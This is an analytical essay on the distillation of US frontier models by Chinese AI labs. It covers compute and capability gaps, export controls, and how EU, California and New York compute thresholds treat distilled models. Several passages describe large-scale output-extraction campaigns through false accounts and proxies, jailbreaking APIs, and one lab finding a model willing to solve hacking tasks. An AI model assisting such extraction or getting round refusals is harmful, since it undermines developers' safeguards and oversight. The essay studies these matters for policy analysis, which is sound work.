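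Some reports give the gap between US and Chinese models as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for the claims that the gap has "effectively closed" and that Anthropic's best model led by 2.7% in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a gap of around 3%. A percentage means little on a scale without a true zero. For example, Kimi K2.6 trailed GPT-5.5 Pro by under 5% on the ECI, but that was still a five-month lag.

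### A two-year lag in training compute

In January 2025 Chinese labs were much further behind in training compute than in capability. Epoch AI tracked the ten largest training runs in China and the ten largest elsewhere. Since late 2021 the compute used in the Chinese runs had grown 2.9-fold a year, compared with 4.8-fold for the others. At its own growth rate, China would need about two years to reach the rest of the world's current level, which implies a gap of roughly eightfold (2.9²). A different trend fit put China's growth at 3.5-fold a year and its lag at a year and a half.

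Those trends are nearly two years old. By Epoch's estimates, DeepSeek's training compute grew about 2.2-fold a year between V3 (December 2024) and V4-Pro (April 2026), which gives a rough update for one lab.

Part of the difference between a two-year lag in compute and a seven-month lag in capability comes from general progress in methods, which lets a lab match another lab's model seven months later with less compute. If better methods cut the necessary compute threefold a year, a plausible round number, they would cut it by a factor of 1.9 in seven months. A lab with an eighth of the frontier's compute would still have only about a quarter of what it needed. Distillation may account for part of that shortfall, and so may better algorithms, uncounted chips and benchmarks that overstate the lab's capability.

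The compute gap also depends on which compute is counted. In Denain and Wu's data, OpenAI's research spending was 35 times MiniMax's. But MiniMax put a larger share of its budget into final training runs, so OpenAI's final runs cost 15 times as much as MiniMax's. For Z.ai, the two ratios are 23 and 18. The spending periods don't match exactly, and Z.ai's total leaves out machines it owns.

Denain and Wu asked whether the way a lab splits its compute between final runs and other research could reveal that it had learned from rivals. A lab behind the frontier can find out what works from the leaders' papers, gossip or model outputs, so it should need fewer experiments and be able to put more of its compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic had just accused it of the largest distillation campaign then known. Z.ai doesn't fit, although Anthropic has since accused it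 too. The share of MiniMax's compute that went to final runs also falls from 22.6% to 12.2% when its video models are excluded. With three companies and such wide error bars, the split can't show which labs distilled.

### When learning from rivals helps the poorer lab more

*Keeping up with the GPTs* starts from the point that a method that doubles every lab's efficiency leaves a tenfold compute gap unchanged. Epoch AI reasons that, to catch up, a lab with little compute needs something that helps it more than it helps rivals with more compute. The essay considers three possible sources of such an advantage.

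Better algorithms are unlikely to explain why some small labs are more capable than their compute predicts. Testing whether a method works at scale takes compute, and some methods save more in larger runs. Richer labs can also outbid poorer ones for researchers. Epoch estimates that junior pay at OpenAI and Anthropic is about twice that at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Small labs do have more reason to look for savings, and they risk less compute when they try an unproven method because their runs are smaller.

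Copying ideas can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But a lab that understands a rival's method immediately may still need three months for a training run, while the rival moves on. Ideas also travel in both directions, and Chinese labs publish many of theirs.

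A weak lab gains more from distilling a strong lab's model than the strong lab gains from distilling the weak one's. Epoch uses a few imperfect cases to estimate how much compute distillation saves. On GPQA, Qwen models distilled from R1 matched models with several times their pre-training compute, and on MATH they matched models with hundreds of times as much or more. Because these results differ so much, neither benchmark is a good guide to general ability. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Epoch's "weak" guess is that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times" without closing it.

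The guess leaves out that rich labs also distil, from their own unreleased models. Distillation gives a poorer lab a teacher it could not have afforded to build, but the advantage shrinks if the richer lab keeps its best teacher to itself, which Epoch lists as one of the method's limits. Another limit is the student's size. R1's student with 1.5 billion parameters did far worse on AIME than the one with 32 billion. A lab still needs enough compute of its own to train and run a student large enough to hold what it learns.

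### What an omitted teacher does to the predictor

An invented example shows how distillation affects predictions of capability from compute. Suppose capability rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and one lab has a tenth of another's compute. Without distillation, the smaller lab's model should trail by 10 points. If it learns from the larger lab's model and this closes 60% of the gap, it trails by 4 points.

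An observer who knows the 10-point rule but doesn't know about the teacher will infer from the 4-point gap that the smaller lab has about 40% of the larger lab's compute (10^(−4/10) ≈ 0.4), when it really has 10%. Another observer, who knows both labs' compute and tries to learn the rule from their scores, will conclude that a tenfold increase in compute adds 4 points instead of 10.

If access controls can halve the effect of distillation, it closes 30% of the gap instead of 60%, and the student trails by 7.

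| Share of the gap that distillation closes | Student trails by | Slope of the line, per tenfold compute | Student's apparent compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 points | 10 | 10% |
| 30% | 7 points | 7 | 20% |
| 60% | 4 points | 4 | 40% |

Neither lab's compute changes between these rows. In general, if the true slope is s, distillation closes a share d of the gap, and the student has a fraction r of the teacher's compute, then the apparent slope is s(1 − d) and the apparent fraction is r^(1−d).

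Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The measured slope is the true slope plus the slope of the missing variable against compute. Here the missing variable is the teacher's help, which adds 6 points to the score of the lab with a tenth of the compute and nothing to the other's. Its slope is therefore −6 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the measured slope is 10 − 6 = 4. The bias appears because the help goes to the lab with less compute. If an outside teacher added 6 points to both labs' scores, the slope would still be 10, and both models would score 6 points higher than expected from their compute.

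Adding a third lab, which also has a tenth of the compute but doesn't distil, makes compute a worse predictor of capability in another way. The third lab trails the teacher by 10 points, while the student trails by only 4 with the same compute. The best-fit line now has a slope of 7 points per tenfold increase in compute and misses each of the two smaller labs by 3 points. Compute explains about 64% of the variation in capability among the three labs, whereas without distillation it would explain all of it.

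The flattened line is especially misleading about the leader, the richer lab. It implies that the lab would gain 4 points from ten times more compute, when it would gain 10, because it has no stronger model to learn from and makes all its progress through its own work.

In the example, distillation shrinks a tenfold gap to an apparent 2.5-fold gap. This fourfold narrowing is roughly what Epoch means by "several times", so the invented 60% is at least consistent with Epoch's guess.

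Real models do show flatter slopes across labs than within them. In Epoch's data, Meta's Llama 2 gained about 11 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute between its 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions, and Alibaba's first Qwen models gained about 15 between 7 and 14 billion. Four models from different labs in the summer of 2025 look quite different:

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute | ECI |
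|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, speculative | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, confident | 140.8 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, likely | 145.8 |

Grok 4 used about a hundred times as much compute as the Qwen model but scored less than 2 points higher. A line from Qwen to GPT-5 has a slope of 3.7, close to the 4 in the example, while the line between OpenAI's two models has a slope of 8.2.

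This evidence doesn't show that distillation caused the flat slope, because several other causes would produce the same pattern in the table as an omitted teacher would. Anthropic says its outputs helped train Qwen 3.5 and later versions, and the American agencies date Alibaba's campaign to late 2025, after the Qwen model in the table came out. GPT-5's compute is also a speculative estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 31 either way. At the top of that range the slope falls to 1.6, and at the bottom GPT-5 used less compute than Qwen. xAI may have had a teacher too. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) recounts Elon Musk's testimony this year that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent.

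### How much of Chinese progress is distillation

In a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, a US official called distillation the main cause of China's catch-up, and others disputed this. The two sides may have been answering different questions. One is how much of a model's ability came through another model's outputs, and the other is how much ability the model would lack if its maker had never had those outputs. The second amount can be far smaller, because labs have substitutes. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, whose author visited most of China's leading labs, describes distillation as a way to fill a gap in those labs' training data. American labs pay companies such as Scale and Mercor for expert work to train on. China has no comparable industry, and one research team that tried local vendors found the quality poor.

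If that is the main reason for distilling, a lab that lost its teacher could pay people for worked solutions, which would be slower and more expensive but wouldn't need scarce chips. Interconnected therefore predicts that a cutoff would be a temporary setback. The blog also predicts that big technology companies will depend less on distillation than independent labs, because they have data from their own users. Anthropic's accusations against Alibaba make that harder to believe, although a company can use a cheap source heavily without depending on it.

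Lambert takes a similar view of the February disclosures. In Interconnects, he accepts that a lab with no training process for a skill can get a massive boost by distilling the model that is best at it. But he would not call distillation crucial to Chinese labs' post-training, and he doubts that anyone could easily express its effect in months of lag. In *The distillation panic*, published there in May, he wrote that stopping labs from jailbreaking APIs was important to the American lead, but objected to the term "distillation attack". The two positions are compatible because a lead of a few months can depend on a factor that explains less than half of the follower's ability.

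Lambert's first assessment dealt with 16 million exchanges, but Anthropic's September counts add up to about 190 million. The larger number weakens any argument that the labs took too little to matter. Sokhansanj makes such an argument about DeepSeek, which had one of China's most powerful models but few exchanges with Claude in February's figures. Anthropic later reported much heavier traffic from DeepSeek, but that traffic came in July, after V4's release, so it can't explain V4. Sokhansanj's argument still holds for V4 unless DeepSeek learned from exchanges that Anthropic missed or from other companies' models, as the American agencies allege for earlier versions.

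The timing of China's catch-up also fits badly with the official's claim. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, a Washington think tank that wants stronger protection for American models, gives approximate values for the ECI gap between the two countries. The gap was about 26 points in September 2023 and about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. By November 2025 it had grown to about 9. The joint advisory dates the campaigns from late 2024, so most of the narrowing happened before they began, and the gap widened during their first year.

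This evidence isn't decisive. Chinese labs could have learned from ChatGPT's outputs in 2023 and 2024 without anyone counting, and many of those outputs were already on web pages. The 3-point gap was also measured just after American labs had introduced reasoning models and before they had scaled them up. The widening doesn't show that distillation failed to help, since the gap might have widened further without it. But anyone who calls distillation the main cause of the narrowing has to explain why so much of the narrowing came before the distillation that has been counted. SCSP itself warns that "convergence does not establish causation" and acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains.

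Sokhansanj concludes that nobody yet knows how much distillation contributes, and proposes that CAISI study it, including whether open models already offer the same help. Given the controlled experiments, millions of traces from Claude very likely helped Chinese coding agents at least somewhat, but there is no comparable evidence that they account for most of China's progress.

### Three other explanations for a small gap

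In the invented example, an observer thought that the student's lab had 40% of the teacher's compute. A lab would also trail by 4 points if it really had 40% and no teacher, if it had a tenth of the compute but algorithms four times as efficient, or if its model was really 10 points behind but had been trained for the tests. Telling these cases apart takes more evidence than compute and a single score.

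Chinese labs clearly do find better algorithms. DeepSeek developed MLA, a form of attention that uses less memory, and GRPO, a widely used method of reinforcement learning. But these labs publish their improvements, and American labs can adopt them within months, so a lasting advantage would have to come from methods that rivals can't or don't copy. Better pre-training algorithms should also improve how well a base model predicts fresh private text for its compute. Fine-tuning on a rival's answers wouldn't affect this measurement, because it is made before any fine-tuning. The comparison would be fairly easy to make with open models if their developers release the base versions.

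**Uncounted compute.** Developers of open models usually publish the number of parameters and training tokens, which makes the compute used in the main training run hard to hide. They could more easily hide the use of smuggled chips, or chips rented abroad, for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, because outsiders have little information about how much compute these take. Smuggling and distillation call for different remedies, since closing the accounts used for distillation would not stop a lab from using a hidden data centre.

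**Training for benchmarks.** Lambert says that Chinese labs approach benchmarks differently, and that this makes them look somewhat closer to American labs than they are. Moonshot's reported results for Kimi K3 support this. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, but none of the 35 tested long documents, cybersecurity or serious mathematics. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro also support it, because they varied depending on who chose the tests.

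scaling01 suggests a way to detect distillation in particular. American models often refuse to help with hacking or with chemical and biological weapons, so a lab can't easily collect good demonstrations of those skills. A student should therefore be weaker at them than its other scores would predict. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 fits: it came close to Opus 4.8 on many coding benchmarks that Zhipu reported, but only equalled the older Opus 4.5 in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks.

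Training for benchmarks would produce the same result, because Zhipu chose the coding tests and the British institute chose the others. Zhipu's next model, GLM 5.3, offers a better test because, according to Anthropic, the lab found another American model that would solve its hacking challenges before releasing it. If GLM 5.3 improved much more at hacking than at comparable skills for which Zhipu had no new teacher model, that would be decent evidence for distillation, though Zhipu may also have built new hacking environments for reinforcement learning at the same time, which could explain the improvement too.

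These explanations can all be partly true, and they interact. A lab with efficient algorithms gets more out of a teacher's text, and a lab that wants high coding scores will ask its teacher for coding examples. The Artificial Analysis index, on which Kimi K3 came closest to the frontier, gives heavy weight to the skills that Chinese labs allegedly took from Claude. Those skills are also the easiest to improve with reinforcement learning, because a computer can check the results.

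### Whether distillation makes export controls look weak

Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. When Chinese models turned out to be good anyway, many people concluded that the restrictions had failed. In February, Anthropic responded that distillation explains much of the models' success.

That argument is partly right, as the invented example shows. Suppose export controls are the whole reason for the tenfold compute gap. An observer who sees a 4-point difference concludes that the controls hold China back by 4 points, but without distillation they would hold it back by 10. The 4-point difference is the combined effect of the controls and distillation, and the observer has attributed it to the controls alone.

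But while distillation continues, a Chinese lab that suddenly had as many chips as its rival would gain only 4 points, so the controls aren't holding China back by 10 points today. The compute gap may be as large as Washington intended and still have a modest effect on capability, because distillation lets labs get around part of it. Reuters draws that conclusion in a report carried by AsiaOne and says distillation could undercut the chip curbs. Anthropic's argument therefore shows what export controls could achieve if distillation stopped, but not that they work well now.

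It gives a good reason to pursue both policies. In the example, the same chip shortage causes a loss of 7 points instead of 4 when the effect of distillation is halved.

The chip controls may also help cause the distillation that offsets them. Lambert points out that Chinese labs have more money than they can spend on chips, and that getting access to a banned API is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors. Paying for another company's outputs is therefore one of the few ways they can still buy computation. A fair assessment of the controls would count this against them. Lambert still thinks restricting chips has far more impact than trying to restrict distillation, because chips are physical goods.

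The argument also depends on distillation having a large effect, which nobody has measured. If Chinese models are good mainly because of better algorithms, the people who called export controls weak were right. If the reason is uncounted chips, then chips are getting past the controls, and the remedy is enforcement. If the models only look good on chosen benchmarks, the controls have worked better than they appear to have, for a reason unrelated to distillation.

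Chips also affect things that a capability score doesn't measure. If two countries have equally good models, the one that can run many more copies, and run them faster, has an advantage. scaling01 gives this as one reason to think ECI lags understate the American lead. Compute also limits how many experiments a lab can try, and Epoch AI expects AI systems that help with research to widen the lead of whoever can run the most of them. Export controls could be working in these respects even while the benchmark lag stays at a few months.

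Anthropic and OpenAI sharply tightened their access controls this autumn, which may make it possible to test whether distillation had been hiding the effect of the chip shortage. If it had, the Chinese lag should now grow even if the compute gap stays the same. The first models trained after the change will probably appear in 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag is weak evidence either way, because Moonshot could have collected training data before the change.

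The result may be hard to interpret, because Washington announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, so chip controls and the distillation crackdown are changing within months of each other. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, already names both as reasons why the lag could reach nine months. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Distillation Attacks Let China Nearly Match US AI Models* summarises a policy paper whose favourable scenario for the United States also combines the two. If the lag grows, supporters of either policy will be able to claim the credit. New chip rules probably act more slowly, since labs keep the processors they already have, so a lag that grew within a few months would be better evidence for the loss of a teacher model than for the effect of the chip rules.

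## How laws with compute thresholds count distillation

A strong teacher makes a student model more capable than the student's own training compute suggests. Some laws still use that compute to decide which developers must take extra safety measures. The main examples are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. None of them adds the compute used to train an outside teacher to the student's total. New York passed a rule covering distilled models but removed it before it took effect.

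In a hypothetical case, a lab uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a student model, partly on outputs bought from a teacher model that another company trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. These figures are close to Epoch AI's estimates for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking and xAI's Grok 4, though there is no evidence that the Qwen model was trained on Grok 4's outputs.

### The EU AI Act

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. These duties apply to any company that supplies the model in the EU, even if it is based elsewhere. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, mainly to postpone rules on high-risk uses. *Beyond Training* (2026),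 a study of how governments could regulate the running of AI models, still lists the threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how to count compute. As a general rule, providers should include all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. The exceptions include "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation", so the teacher's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP doesn't count.

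The compute used to run the teacher counts toward the threshold if the text it produced isn't public. The provider must also count the compute used to generate text it discards, so a lab that generates 100 answers and keeps the best 10 has to count all 100. The guidelines make no exception for text from another company's model.

Counting the compute used to generate the teacher's data adds little to the invented student's total. Lambert estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for two of the campaigns against Claude. Generating that many would take between 3 × 10²² and 8 × 10²³ FLOP, depending on the teacher's size, which brings the student's total to 5.8 × 10²⁴ at most. To reach 10²⁵, the lab would need about 2.5 trillion tokens from a teacher with a trillion active parameters. Alibaba's alleged campaign might have been that large, but only at the top of the range of estimates.

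The guidelines treat a teacher's weights differently from its outputs. A provider that builds a model from existing weights must add the compute used to train them to its own total. If the lab had started from the teacher's weights, its model would have been far over the threshold.

Under a separate test, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. Fine-tuning on a teacher model's answers, which took the s1 team 26 minutes, almost never takes that much.

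DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tells companies that they must take the original model's compute into account for a distilled version. This conflicts with the exception for parent models, but it may be partly right for distillation within one company. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and the passage that says this mentions distillation. A smaller version that a company distills from its own model could therefore carry the same duties as the original, while one distilled by a rival would not.

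The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) also mentions guidelines dated 28 April 2026 but reports no change in how providers should count distillation.

The EU could still apply the stricter rules to the student because of its capabilities. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* lists some of the criteria, including the model's size, its benchmark results and how widely people use it in the EU. The model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. A student that nearly matched its teacher could plausibly be designated, but one a year behind might not be.

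Designation depends on the Commission noticing the model, because under the current guidelines a provider whose own model stays below the compute threshold has no duty to notify the Commission, however capable the model is. Designation also seems to be getting little attention. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that prioritized a review of the compute threshold and moved the systemic-risk criteria down the list.

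### California and New York

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It doesn't include the compute used to train a teacher model. The hypothetical student used a twentieth of the threshold, and adding even the largest estimate for running the teacher would leave it far below. The law also doesn't let officials designate a model because of its capabilities.

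*California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and could need further legislation.

New York's first version of the RAISE Act would have treated the student differently. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that "frontier models" included models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and models distilled from them. The law defined distillation as using a larger model, "or the output therefrom", to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. That wording would have covered a lab that only bought the larger model's text. The lab could still have argued that its student wasn't smaller than the teacher, or that their capabilities weren't similar enough.

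Even then, the law might not have covered the lab itself. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it applied only to developers whose compute had cost over $5 million for at least one frontier model and over $100 million overall. At the rate DeepSeek reported for V3, training the student would cost about $8 million. A lab would need to train about a dozen such models to reach $100 million, so the law could have covered a large company but not a startup with an identical model.

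In March 2026, New York replaced these tests with definitions closer to California's. Cooley reports that the amendment removed both the distillation rule and the dollar threshold for models. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) gives the final law's effective date as 1 January 2027, so the distillation rule never applied to anyone.

The final version also exempts companies that only use or build applications on other developers' models, including through an API (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The student's lab couldn't rely on this exemption because it trains its own model, but the law doesn't cover it because it used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

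| Law | What counts towards the student's total | Does the compute rule catch it? | Could officials designate it for its capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10²⁵ | Its own training, plus running the teacher | Only with trillions of tokens from a large teacher | Yes |
| SB 53, 10²⁶ | Its own training | No | No |
| RAISE Act, first version | Not decisive, since the teacher's compute exceeded 10²⁶ | Probably the model, but the lab only if it had spent enough | No |
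| RAISE Act, final version, 10²⁶ | Its own training | No | No |

Counting the teacher's training in full would bring the student's total to 5.05 × 10²⁶, which is over every threshold. But it would also put a university's small model over every threshold if that model were trained on a thousand of the teacher's answers. A rule based on inherited compute would therefore need to measure how much the student learned, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

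### Finding out who the teacher was

The EU already requires some disclosure about teacher models. At 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the student is well above 10²³, the level at which the Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose. Its provider must therefore publish a summary of the training data, even if the model is open-source. The provider must state in the summary whether it used synthetic data from other AI models and identify those models, according to Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data*.

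A lab that collected the outputs through false accounts has a reason not to comply, because an honest summary would be a public admission. A lab that bought its data may not know how much compute went into it, or how many answers the seller threw away. The European Commission recognised this in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), and proposed to accept reasonable estimates if the lab documented its method. The final guidelines instead allow a general error margin of 30%.

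The lab probably doesn't know the teacher's size, so its estimate of the compute used to generate the training tokens could be wrong by a factor of ten. With 150 billion tokens, that error would change the student's total only from about 5.0 to 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still well below 10²⁵. With several trillion tokens, whether the student passes 10²⁵ FLOP could depend on the teacher's size, which the lab would have no good way to find out.

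Another gap is that providers needn't count the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic text, because they may be unable to tell it from other public text. A supplier could put a teacher model's answers online, and providers who trained student models on those answers would then not have to count that compute.

Regulators also have little ability to check what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that authorities in the EU, the US and the UK rely on developers' own compute figures, and that none has an independent technical way to detect distillation used to stay below a threshold. The European Commission can demand information from providers of general-purpose models and, since 2 August 2026, can enforce the rules with fines, but its evaluation unit has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).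 The teacher model's owner has the best records of what it sold, though a proxy service can hide which lab received it.

The problem also exists within a single company. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a student that falls below. Whether this works depends on how thoroughly authorities verify compute reports and whether they look for unreleased models. In the EU, it might also fail because a model can fall under the AI Act even if its developer never releases it publicly, as Andrš warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026). The developer might then have duties for the teacher, whatever the student's compute total. This wouldn't help with the invented student, whose teacher belongs to someone else.

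### Whether to keep the thresholds

The case for compute thresholds is mostly practical. The European Commission points out that training compute combines model size and amount of data in one number, which providers can estimate fairly easily. Providers also plan their compute before a large run, so they can tell regulators about a model before it exists. In the consultation, officials said compute was the best metric for legal certainty and called benchmarks "too immature" to provide reliable criteria. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that compute is the most concrete of several ways to identify systemic-risk models under the AI Act.

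Distillation does little to weaken this argument as it applies to the leading labs. They have no stronger outside model to learn from, so they still need enormous compute and will cross any sensible threshold. The models that a threshold misses come mostly from followers.

The debate in Europe has mostly been about the opposite problem, that the 10²⁵ threshold catches too many models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported revising the threshold.

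A higher threshold would leave more student models below it. The main training run of DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and later training probably brought the total above 10²⁵. If the EU raised its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, the model would fall far below it, and only a designation could bring it under the stricter rules.

The main argument for adding capability tests is that very little compute can change a model a great deal. DLA Piper reports seeing institutions quickly change what open models could do by fine-tuning them on fairly small datasets, using far less than a third of the original compute. A test of the finished model would detect such a change whether it came from a teacher model, a better algorithm or hidden chips.

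Test results depend on who chooses the tasks, as CAISI found with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and a regulator can't test a model until it exists. The delay is a serious problem for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded. Disclosure could help, because a lab that named a leading model as its teacher before release would give officials a reason to test the student first, even if they couldn't work out how much compute it had inherited.
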